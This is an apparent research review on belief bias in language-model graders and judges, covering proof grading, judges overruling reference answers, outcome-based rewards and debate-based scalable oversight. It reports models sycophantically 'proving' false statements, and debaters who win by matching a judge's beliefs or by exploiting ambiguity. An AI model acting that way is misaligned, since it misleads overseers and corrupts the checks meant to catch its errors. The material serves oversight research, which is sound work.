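|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.6 points | +3.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −3.4 points | +1.5 points |

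Both models gave far higher marks when they had the reference. The flawed proofs were largely paraphrases of it, so a model that compared the two texts without following the argument would have found them nearly identical. However, the marking scheme came with the reference, and a list of things that earn points may raise marks by itself. After fine-tuning on such proofs, both models' average errors were below one point with or without the reference.

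Research mathematics has no marking schemes. In *LemmaBench* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 tried to prove research-level lemmas and then graded their own proofs. Mathematicians reviewed 44 of the proofs the models had accepted and confirmed 83% of GPT-5's and 67% of Gemini's.

### Weak graders and biased graders

A grader that accepts a bad proof may have trusted the conclusion, or may have been unable to find the error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that this inability matters. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by three models that were then among the strongest. For 78.5% of the solutions, the problem was open-ended, so a grader could not rely on having seen a short answer in training.

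Weaker graders still accepted nearly everything. GPT-4.1's published averages imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones. Graders that were worse at solving hard problems also tended to be worse at finding errors. More reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 61 at low effort to 75 at high effort, but taking a majority vote of many quick gradings by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B made little difference. These results are consistent with graders that were weak at the task and generally inclined to say "correct", though a belief that the theorem was true could have contributed.

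Ability is only part of the explanation, at least when models write proofs. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 504 competition problems to make plausible but false statements, and asked models to prove them. GPT-5 produced a "proof" 29% of the time and DeepSeek V3.1 70%. On the proof-style problems, GPT-5 did this for 48% of the statements whose true originals it had failed to solve, but also for 22% of those whose originals it had solved. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 43% and 42%.

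*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports an even stronger result on artificial, self-contradictory problems. GPT-5.2 accepted 36% of them, rising to 70% when the researchers excluded samples for which the model was not competent enough. Models can therefore accept a false or contradictory task even when they have the relevant skill. But in both studies the task implied that the statement was true or the problem solvable, so the failures look more like sycophancy than the influence of a model's own prior belief. Neither study asked the models to grade anyone else's work.

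### When a grader overrules the answer key

A grader can also reject sound work. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls this an over-critical mistake, and calls passing a wrong step an under-critical one. A grader's belief about the answer could cause either mistake. For example, a grader who has the wrong answer in mind has a reason to doubt a correct solution.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with factual questions instead of proofs. Thirteen models had to mark answers against a supplied reference, which the researchers sometimes replaced with a false one. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for instance, they changed the reference from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A judge that followed its instructions would then mark "Joyce John II" correct and "Gianluigi Buffon" incorrect. Half the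 answers matched the reference each time, so guessing would score 50%.

The table gives results for science questions from the SciQ dataset, with false references drawn at random from other questions that have the same type of answer.

| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
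| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

In most of the errors, the judge rejected an answer that matched the false reference. The two judges that reasoned by default did much better, but asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss from 49 to 66 points. Stronger instructions reduced the loss to 34. When the false references were plausible, GPT-4o lost only 22 points, and step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 18.

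Lee and colleagues conclude that judges give their own knowledge priority over the reference. They found that false references reduced accuracy more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, and hardly at all when the false reference was the judge's own mistaken answer. The second result is weaker support than it seems. It comes from questions on which the judge disagreed with the true reference, so a judge that overruled references it disagreed with should have graded badly when given the true one. Instead, its accuracy was nearly the same with both references. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't seem to make a judge overrule a reference. The judge may also have to be confident, or the reference may have to be so absurd that it looks like a clerical error.

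Such conflicts may be rare when the references are genuine. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had reached with a reference and found one error. The judge had ignored the reference and accepted an answer that was right on a more obvious reading of the question, as a human marker might well have done.

For proofs, the closest evidence is Luong and colleagues' finding that the grader was harsh on unconventional solutions. This could be because those solutions differed from the reference solution, not because of the grader's own judgment of the mathematics.

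### What rewarding final answers may teach

Developers often train models to reason by having them write many solutions, comparing each final answer with a key, and reinforcing the solutions that match. The student's sum with two cancelling errors would earn full reward. This training does not directly discourage such errors, and a model trained this way may treat a right answer as proof of right reasoning when it later grades other solutions.

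The danger is clearest when the grader's training labels come from final answers. Math-Shepherd, a grader that Zheng and colleagues tested, was trained on labels that estimate how often a step leads to the right answer. Suppose a model continues eight times from "there are 11 numbers" and reaches the right answer, 110, six times, either by making a second error or by correcting the first without saying so. The false step then gets a score of 0.75, and the grader is trained to rate it highly.

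On ProcessBench, Math-Shepherd scored 31.5, while a grader of similar size trained on human judgements of each step scored 56.5. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because labels based on final answers reward flawed steps that happen to lead to the correct answer, and because those labels depend on which model wrote the continuations. The two graders also started from different models, which may explain some of the gap. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared graders in a shared training setup, and a grader trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels" still did very badly at locating errors.

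There is less evidence about models rewarded only for solving problems. Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, rewarding either any right answer or only right answers with a sound derivation. Checking the derivation raised the larger model's average across seven tests from 43.2% to 47.1%, although its score on one, SuperGPQA, fell by almost ten points. These tests mostly measure final answers, so the result shows that stricter rewards can produce better solvers, but not how either reward affects a model's grading.

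Training on final answers seems to leave habits that carry over to proofs. In the olympiad study, many models put a final answer in a box even when the problem didn't require one. One of them, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number satisfied a problem's conditions, but then boxed only the number 2.

Yet models trained to reason are generally better graders than other models, even though their training has relied heavily on final-answer rewards. DeepSeek V3.2 judged 77% of the PRIME solutions correctly without thinking and 87% with thinking. If these rewards do make graders trust right answers too much, better reasoning has so far more than offset that on this kind of test.

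## When a conclusion should count in judging an argument

The experiments so far treat any influence of the conclusion on the verdict as a mistake. This is fair for syllogisms, because a careful reader can check the logic completely. Harder arguments can rarely be checked that thoroughly, and someone grading a forty-page proof will miss things. But if the proof derives a false statement from axioms the grader trusts, a step must be wrong somewhere, even if the grader can't find it, so the grader should count the false conclusion as evidence against the proof.

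### Reasoning backwards

A valid argument with true premises cannot have a false conclusion. So a judge who is sure of the premises and nearly sure that the conclusion is false should think the argument is probably invalid. If the judge is instead sure that the argument is valid, they should think at least one premise is probably false.

G. E. Moore used this kind of reasoning against sceptics, who argue that nobody can know there is an external world. Moore (1962) claimed to have proved that there is one by holding up his hands. He set three conditions for a proof: the premise must differ from the conclusion, he must know that the premise is true, and the conclusion must follow from it. He also answered a sceptical argument from Bertrand Russell, who had denied that Moore could know for certain that he was looking at a pencil. Moore traced this denial to four assumptions. He was more certain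 about the pencil than about any of the four, so he could reject the argument without saying which assumption was false.

Probability theory shows why people can be right to reject an argument even when they can't say what is wrong with it. If the premises guarantee the conclusion, the chance that they are all true can't be higher than the chance that the conclusion is true. Someone who gives the conclusion a 1% chance can therefore give four premises at most a 1% chance of all being true. Their doubts about the four must add up to at least 99%, but split evenly, that could leave each premise about 75% likely, so none of them has to look absurd.

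If people may reject an argument because its conclusion seems false, they might dismiss any argument they dislike. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), thinks such reasoning is generally illegitimate but allows exceptions. Zeno's contemporaries in ancient Greece were entitled to reject his arguments that motion is impossible, even though they almost certainly lacked the mathematics to find the flaw. They had far better grounds for believing in motion than for trusting their ability to check his reasoning. People seldom have such strong grounds for a political opinion or a philosophical theory.

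### An illustration with numbers

How much weight a judge should give an argument's conclusion depends on what else the judge knows. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of 200 arguments are valid, and a judge's check passes 90% of the valid ones and 30% of the invalid ones. Then 90 valid and 30 invalid arguments pass, so an argument that passes has a 0.75 probability of being valid.

Now suppose the judge knows that the premises are true and also has independent evidence against the conclusion. Such evidence turns up 5% of the time when a conclusion is true and 95% of the time when it is false. Valid arguments from true premises always have true conclusions, so the evidence turns up for 5% of them. If half of the invalid arguments have true conclusions, it turns up for 50% of those. Among the arguments that passed, the evidence therefore turns up for 4.5 valid and 15 invalid ones, and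 the probability of validity falls to 4.5 ÷ 19.5, or about 0.23.

The table changes the assumptions about the premises and the evidence. It assumes that when the premises are false, half of all conclusions are true whether or not the argument is valid.

| What the judge knows about the premises | Evidence about the conclusion | Probability that the argument is valid |
|---|---|---|
| They are true | None | 0.75 |
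| They are true | Against it | 0.23 |
| They have a 50% chance of being true | Against it | 0.62 |
| They are false | Against it | 0.75 |
| They are true | Equally strong, but for it | 0.85 |

When the premises are uncertain, much of the doubt raised by a false conclusion falls on them rather than on the logic. In the third row, the chance that the premises are true drops from 50% to about 25%, and the chance that the argument is valid drops less than it would if the premises were certain. When the judge already knows that the premises are false, a false conclusion is no surprise and provides no evidence about the logic.

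That last case matters for the syllogism experiments because the valid syllogisms with implausible conclusions all have a false premise. Experimenters ask people and models only to suppose that the premise is true, which doesn't make it evidence. A student who believes that some addictive things are cheap has no reason to doubt the logic of an argument that starts by denying it, so this defence of using conclusions does not excuse belief bias on syllogisms.

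The defence also justifies rejecting an argument for its false conclusion better than accepting one for its true conclusion. Strong evidence against a conclusion lowers the probability that the argument is valid from 0.75 to 0.23, but equally strong evidence for it raises the probability only to 0.85, because plenty of invalid arguments have true conclusions. The defence is therefore weakest for the most common error among the students tested in 1983 and many of the models tested since, which was to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion was true.

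The 0.23 depends heavily on two of the invented numbers. If 95% of invalid arguments had true conclusions, the same evidence would lower the probability only to 0.61. And if the judge's check passed 99% of valid arguments and only 1% of invalid ones, an argument that passed would still have a 0.91 chance of being valid after the evidence. The conclusion is most useful to judges who are bad at checking arguments, but they are also the most likely to rely on it too much.

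### Scientists and unwelcome results

Jonathan Koehler studied how much scientists let results affect their view of research methods. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes two experiments from Koehler's 1993 paper. In one, Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two made-up issues, then showed them studies of high or low quality. They rated studies more favourably when the results agreed with their new beliefs, especially if those beliefs were strong.

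The other experiment used people with real convictions. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the paper, Koehler sent a report of an invented telepathy experiment to each of 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. The reports varied in the quality of the methods and in whether the result was positive, and a few left the result out. About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied. Both groups rated experiments higher when they supported their side. The effect was larger among the sceptics, though with so few replies the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p < 0.10).

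This may be partly reasonable, because good experiments are more likely than bad ones to get the right answer. Someone almost certain that telepathy doesn't exist should therefore take a positive result as a sign that something went wrong in the laboratory. But this reasoning applies only to faults that a reader can't see. Koehler's reports described how the experimenters randomised the trials, how they separated the sender from the receiver, and whether the scorers knew the right answers. A positive result might suggest fraud or an undetected leak of information, but it doesn't make the described randomisation any worse. If the scientists were rating the methods described, the result should have made little difference.

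Whether a conclusion follows depends only on the argument's text, so the conclusion's truth matters only because judges can't always see everything relevant in the text.

An older experiment led to a clearer dispute over what is rational. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave two invented studies of the death penalty to 24 students who supported it and 24 who opposed it. One study found that executions deterred murder and the other did not. The experimenters swapped the studies' methods for half the students, but each side still thought the study supporting its own view was better. Lord and his co-authors partly defended the students, arguing that people with good reason to believe something can reasonably give more credence to studies that agree with it.

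Kelly objects that this makes rational belief depend on the order in which people happen to encounter the evidence. If two equally reliable experts disagree, someone who hears the first, forms a belief and then discounts the second will side with the first. If they had heard the experts in the opposite order, they would have sided with the second on exactly the same evidence.

This is a good objection to discounting evidence, but it doesn't rule out every use of prior belief. Probability theory gives the same answer in either order, and it allows a surprising result to lower one's opinion of a study. But the study must also lower one's confidence in the belief, at least a little, unless it was worthless. The theory forbids marking a study down because it conflicts with a belief and then treating the belief as if it had survived a test. In a passage that MacCoun quotes, Lord and his co-authors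 likewise say that the students' main failing was using the evidence to strengthen the very belief that had justified reading it in a biased way.

### Looking harder at unwelcome arguments

A judge can also use a conclusion to decide how closely to check an argument. Kelly imagines Socrates arguing that people have immortal souls, and a listener, Cebes, who is sure that they don't. In one version, Cebes concludes that the argument must have a hidden flaw and stops there. In another, the same suspicion makes him study the argument until he finds a word whose meaning changes halfway through. Kelly thinks the second Cebes has done nothing wrong. His disbelief led him to look, but he rejects the argument because of the flaw, which would be just as good a reason if a believer had found it.

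People seem to behave like the second Cebes. MacCoun recounts a 1977 experiment in which Michael Mahoney sent behaviour-modification experts different versions of a research manuscript. Reviewers who disliked the results were significantly more likely to notice a typing error that had got into the manuscript by accident. Edwards and Smith later found that people examined evidence more extensively when it went against their beliefs, especially when they felt strongly about the issue.

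Each flaw found this way is real, but the tally can mislead. Suppose a judge reads 50 invalid arguments on each side of a question. An ordinary check finds the flaw in 70% of them, and a more thorough check finds it in 90%. If the judge uses the more thorough check only on the side it disagrees with, it will report 35 bad arguments for its own view and 45 against it, although the two sides are equally bad. Kelly accepts something close to this, arguing that people who know about the tendency should be less confident in beliefs that have probably benefited from it. A developer who uses a model as a judge can do better by requiring equal checking of both sides.

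### How convinced you are and how far you moved

Outside formal logic, the conclusion seems even harder to set aside. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, psychologists who study everyday reasoning, hold that an argument's strength depends partly on what its audience already believes. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, treat an argument as a claim C plus evidence e, and use Bayes' theorem to work out how probable the claim is once the evidence is in:

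P(C given e) = P(e given C) × P(C) ÷ [P(e given C) × P(C) + P(e given not C) × P(not C)]

In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) develop a general theory in which arguments of the same form can be strong or weak depending on their content. Their examples include arguments that textbooks call fallacies. "This drug is safe, because trials found no toxic effects" can be a good argument, even though it has the same form as "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't", which is a terrible one. A proper trial would probably have detected a toxic effect if there were one, whereas nobody has a test that would detect the absence of ghosts. The existence of ghosts is also much less likely to begin with than the safety of a drug.

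P(C) is the prior belief, so this looks like a licence for belief bias. But the theory separates two quantities that a single rating runs together. One is how probable the claim is after the argument, which depends on the prior. The other is how far the argument should move someone, which Hahn and Oaksford call its force. One measure of force is the likelihood ratio:

P(e given C) ÷ P(e given not C)

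The likelihood ratio does not include the prior. To update a belief, you multiply the prior odds of the claim by this ratio. An argument with a ratio of 4 raises a doubter's confidence in the claim from 10% to 31% and a sympathiser's from 80% to 94%. They still disagree about how likely the claim is, but they can agree that the argument multiplied its odds by 4.

Force also explains what is wrong with "God exists, because God exists". The argument is valid, and a believer will think it sound, but it should not persuade anyone. (Moore's first condition, that the premise must differ from the conclusion, also rules it out.) Asking whether the conclusion follows is therefore too crude a test for informal arguments, and judges need to say how much the premises, if true, would support the conclusion.

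MacCoun notes, however, that people misjudge what a study shows as well as starting from different priors, and that much of the evidence of bias concerns the likelihood ratio. Asking a judge for this ratio makes the right question explicit, but the answer may still be biased.

### Counting the same evidence twice

So a judge that uses everything it knows may be right to lower its estimate from 0.75 to 0.23. The lower estimate becomes a problem when the judge passes it to someone else.

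Suppose the judge and a supervisor have both seen the same evidence against the conclusion, and such evidence turns up ten times as often for invalid arguments as for valid ones. After checking the steps, the judge puts the odds of validity at 3 to 1. It then divides them by ten to account for the evidence, which gives 0.3 to 1, and reports a probability of 0.23. The supervisor thinks this reflects only the steps, so it divides the odds by ten again, to 0.03 to 1, a probability of about 0.03. They have counted the same evidence twice, even though each did the arithmetic correctly.

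Counting the same evidence more than once causes a larger error when there are more judges. If three judges with independent checks all pass the argument, its probability of validity should be 0.73 after counting the evidence once. But if each judge includes the evidence in its own report, and the supervisor combines the three reports as if they were independent, the result is below 0.03. Copies of a single model would also tend to miss the same flaws, so their checks wouldn't be independent.

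A supervisor can avoid this if judges report three things separately:

- whether the conclusion follows from the premises, or how strongly they would support it if true
- whether the premises are true
- whether the judge accepts the conclusion, and on what other evidence

One argument in the 1983 experiments concludes that some cigarettes are not addictive. A good judge would report that the conclusion follows, that the premise about addictive things is false, and that it does not accept the conclusion. For the version that ends "some addictive things are not cigarettes", it would report that the conclusion doesn't follow but that it accepts it anyway. A single score for "quality" would hide how differently these two arguments fail. Reporting these judgments separately also fits the limits of formal methods. *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* (Hahn, 2020) points out that neither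 logic nor probability theory can determine whether an argument's premises are true.

A supervisor who knows nothing about the subject and can have only one number is better off with the combined figure of 0.23, because it includes knowledge the supervisor lacks. All three reports are more useful, though, because the supervisor can work out the combined figure from them but can't recover them from the combined figure without knowing what went into it.

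A more serious problem is that asking for separate answers does not make them independent. In the Qwen and Gemma models described earlier, the internal directions for "valid" and "true" overlapped, so whether a model accepts the conclusion could easily affect its answer about whether the argument is valid. A supervisor can check for this by giving the judge arguments of the same form, some with conclusions it accepts and some with conclusions it rejects, and comparing its answers about validity.

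### Strong arguments for forbidden acts

Judging an argument is different from acting on it. In MacCoun's account of decision theory, weighing the evidence gives a probability, and a separate standard of proof determines how high that probability must be before someone acts. The standard depends on the cost of each kind of error:

threshold = cost of wrongly acting ÷ (cost of wrongly acting + cost of wrongly refusing)

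If wrongly acting would be 999 times as bad as wrongly refusing, a model should act only if it is more than 99.9% sure that acting is right. It could then think an argument for a drastic act was 95% likely to be right and still be correct to refuse. MacCoun adds that the harm from a mistake can justify a stricter standard for acting, but not a different reading of the evidence. So refusing gives the model no reason to call the argument bad.

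The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 applies a similar approach to a short list of acts that Claude must never carry out, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should refuse to cross these limits even when presented with a seemingly compelling argument, including one it thought of itself. It may still grant that the argument is interesting and plausible. This is stricter than a threshold, because no degree of confidence would justify crossing a limit. A threshold works only if the model's confidence is reliable, and Anthropic says it puts safety first because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it.

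Another reason to be strict is that people who want a model to cross a limit can keep trying arguments until one works. In the earlier illustration, a passed check raised the probability of validity to 0.75 because invalid arguments passed less often. If a user sends only arguments that will pass, passing is not evidence of validity, so the probability stays at 0.5. Evidence against the conclusion then lowers it to 0.09.

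The constitution also tells Claude to treat a moral conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing each step looks. This is Moore's reply to the sceptic applied to ethics. It is sensible advice for a model deciding what to do, but a model that followed it when grading someone else's argument would be letting the conclusion affect its report on the logic.

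OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, addresses a milder version of the problem. Under its 2025 versions, models should describe the significant views on contested questions fairly, explain the assumptions and values behind them, and give more attention to those with better evidence. A model can follow this guidance and present a strong case for a position without endorsing it. But a model could explain a view fairly and still misjudge whether an argument for it works.

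In principle, one model can have both habits, but it is an open question whether training either one weakens the other. Learning to follow arguments wherever they lead might make a model easier to talk into harmful acts. If it instead learns to distrust arguments for alarming conclusions, it might start seeing flaws that aren't there, even in sound arguments that its own developer's safety measures are inadequate.

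Steered models lost accuracy on general exam questions, which is some reason to expect side effects, but those exams tested knowledge rather than willingness to act. A direct test would use arguments for harmless acts and arguments of the same form for forbidden acts, with half of each valid. Before and after training a model either to judge validity or to refuse, researchers would ask it whether each conclusion follows and, separately, whether it would carry out the act. If judging validity and refusing are independent, training the model to do one should not change how it does the other.

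## Debate and oversight experiments with judges who hold prior beliefs

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on work that the supervisor could not check alone. One method is to ask a second system to look for mistakes in the work. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei based a procedure on this idea in their 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. When developers use debate for training, they reward the winner.

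### What debate asks of the judge

Debate should make the judge's task smaller. If one system claims that a thousand-step calculation is correct, its opponent can object to a single step, and the judge has to check only that step. A dishonest debater must defend at least one false step, and an honest opponent can point to it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the 2018 paper's theoretical result that, with two perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take far too long to run.

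Debate works only if the judge correctly answers the small question that the debate ends on. It also assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true when the judge already believes the lie.

A judge with belief bias tends to pick the side it already agreed with. Debaters then get more reward for defending that side, so they learn to match the judge's beliefs. As a result, the supervisor gets the least reliable verdicts on questions the judge was wrong about, which are the ones that needed a debate.

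Suppose a judge's prior belief is right on 70 of 100 questions. After the debates, the judge is right on 67 of those 70 and on 12 of the other 30. Overall accuracy has risen from 70% to 79%, but accuracy on the 30 questions where the prior belief was wrong is only 40%, worse than tossing a coin.

With the same numbers, the debater who defends the judge's prior belief wins 85 of the 100 debates, 67 in which the belief is true and 18 in which it is false. The debater who defends the truth wins 79. A debater that can choose its side would therefore win more often by agreeing with the judge than by defending the truth, and would learn to do so. Of the judge's 21 wrong verdicts, 18 uphold a false belief that the judge held from the start, so adding more judges with the same beliefs would not average those errors away.

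### Allowing for a judge's mistakes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has studied how to make debate safe when judges are fallible. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer could argue for trusting a system trained through debate. The argument depends on four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate means it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and its users can tolerate some errors. Belief bias threatens the second claim, because a system can also win by telling judges what they already believe.

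*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial remedy for judges' mistaken beliefs. It assumes that the judge answers at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, say 1%, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on up to 1% of the questions, and he chooses which ones. Alice can win only if her case holds up whichever answers Bob replaces. A case that relies on one of the judge's wrong answers would fail, because Bob could replace that answer.

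The difficulty is deciding what the 1% is a percentage of. A judge's mistaken beliefs about vaccines might affect far less than 1% of all the questions people ask, but most of the questions in a debate about vaccines. If the limit applies to questions in general, Bob can overwrite every answer that matters, and Alice loses even when she is right. The researcher Wei Dai raised a version of this objection in a comment on the proposal. If the limit applies to questions in debates, the judge may well be wrong on more than 1% of them, especially since trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that people answer badly.

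Choosing the percentage is also hard when the correct answers are unknown. Irving suggests learning about the judge's errors by giving teams of experts more time on the same questions. Another option is to raise the limit until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it a little, but this bases the limit on practicality rather than safety.

Other proposals deal with how debaters exploit a judge. UK AISI cites 2020 experiments in which malicious debaters could win with ambiguous language or complicated arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved earlier copy of its opponent, might counter the ambiguity. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes adding a third system that flags claims likely to exploit human biases.

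### People with beliefs about COVID-19

Early debate experiments largely avoided prior beliefs by design. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. The judges had no prior opinions about the stories, so the debates could inform them, but there were no mistaken beliefs to correct.

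Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that several early studies found judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate. One of these, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in 2024, used language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. In that study, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge.

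Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Judges first said whether a claim was true, for instance that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure. They then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The models could cite web sources, including misinformation that supported the false side. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

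| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The paper's summary reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures are debate's lead over consultancy, not the gain from before a debate to after it. Both groups gained about seven points from debate itself. Debate's lead was larger among mainstream judges because they did so badly with a consultant, but a test of whether the two groups responded differently was not significant (p = 0.13).

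Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who was always 50% confident would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

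Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 debate judges from people who had already done the consultancy sessions, favouring those who engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's lead may therefore come from having more careful and more practised judges, although the two groups were similarly accurate before the discussions.

### Whether debate corrects mistakes

Judges' general attitudes to COVID-19 poorly predicted who was mistaken about the specific claims. Before any discussion, mainstream judges and sceptics were almost equally accurate. Testing whether debate corrects mistakes therefore requires separating the sessions in which the judge's first answer was right from those in which it was wrong.

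An experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, allows the same comparison. They asked people about ten technologies that few of them knew well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each specific claim, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Someone who thinks that no supersonic airliner ever flew will tend to doubt that claim.

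In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Because that group started below the 50% expected from guessing, part of the rise may be regression to the mean. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Among 80 people who talked to a consultant, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%.

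The next table splits both experiments by the judge's first answer, using percentages calculated from the published figures.

| Experiment | Sessions | First answer right: still right afterwards | First answer wrong: right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 85% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 448 | 69% | 46% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 324 | 84% | 35% |
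| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 56% | 41% |

In both experiments, debate did better than consultancy only among people who were right to begin with. People who started out wrong corrected themselves no more often after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. These people behaved much like the hypothetical judge described earlier, who was right on 40% of the questions where the prior belief was wrong.

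The consultancy sessions suggest why. In the COVID-19 study, 75% of mistaken judges switched to the right answer when the consultant argued for it, but only 19% did when the consultant defended their mistake. In a debate, mistaken judges always hear the case for the truth, but they also hear a defence of what they already think. The second debater makes judges less likely to be talked out of a correct belief, but also makes it easier for them to keep a false one.

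After a debate, 62% of the COVID-19 judges who had been wrong with low confidence corrected their answer, compared with 33% of those who had been wrong with high confidence. This difference is consistent with belief bias, but it does not show that the confident judges weighed the arguments unfairly, because people should need stronger evidence to change a belief they hold more confidently.

These shares need caution because some of the changes may be guesses. A person who guessed both times would correct half of their wrong answers and change half of their right answers to wrong ones, without learning anything. Neither experiment had a group that answered twice with nothing in between, which would have shown how many changes came from guessing. The consultancy sample of 80 is also small.

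Judges may also have prior beliefs about the AI system itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was usually but not always correct, then had them assess its answers to hard questions. Reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were incorrect. A supervisor who expects a capable system to be right may therefore interpret their own research as confirming its answers.

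### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Model judges have learned beliefs of their own, even if developers use them to avoid those of human judges. Experimenters can also assign beliefs to a model, as Rahman and colleagues did when they gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants in their study.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |
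| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

The judge's gain in accuracy is surprising, because the personas were meant to give it other people's beliefs, many of them sceptical. The personas may have changed how the model answered without giving it those beliefs. After a debate, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges on 66% of claims with personas and 68% without them, so the personas did not make it judge more like the people it was imitating. The high score is therefore weak evidence that a judge with strong prior beliefs can supervise well.

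Rahman and colleagues also tested 184 claims about climate change, but only on AI judges. As with the COVID-19 claims, a consultant who argued for the truth raised the judges' accuracy, and one who argued for a falsehood sharply lowered it. Debate gave steadier results.

Carro and colleagues put a true or false general belief into the judge's instructions and compared the judge's accuracy before and after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, from 52% to 51%, because judges given the true belief improved from 91% to 93% while those given the false one fell from 13% to 8%. Among judges given a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 17% to 6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

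These results may partly reflect judges sticking to false beliefs because they were told to answer from an assigned point of view, though they were also told to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. All these judges are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

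Adding judges did not reliably help either. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer about 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges gave up right answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28% of the time. Copies of one model seem to follow the majority whether or not it is right.

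### Debaters with beliefs of their own

If judges reward agreement, debaters should learn to agree with them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested whether models already do this without any training on debates. The researchers asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They kept 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed consistent when the wording changed. Then they described a judge who would probably disagree with the model and let the model choose which side to defend.

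The models often switched to the side that the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely departed from their own views when the researchers left out the description of the judge. That description was fictional. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective, so the models were matching a belief suggested only by the description.

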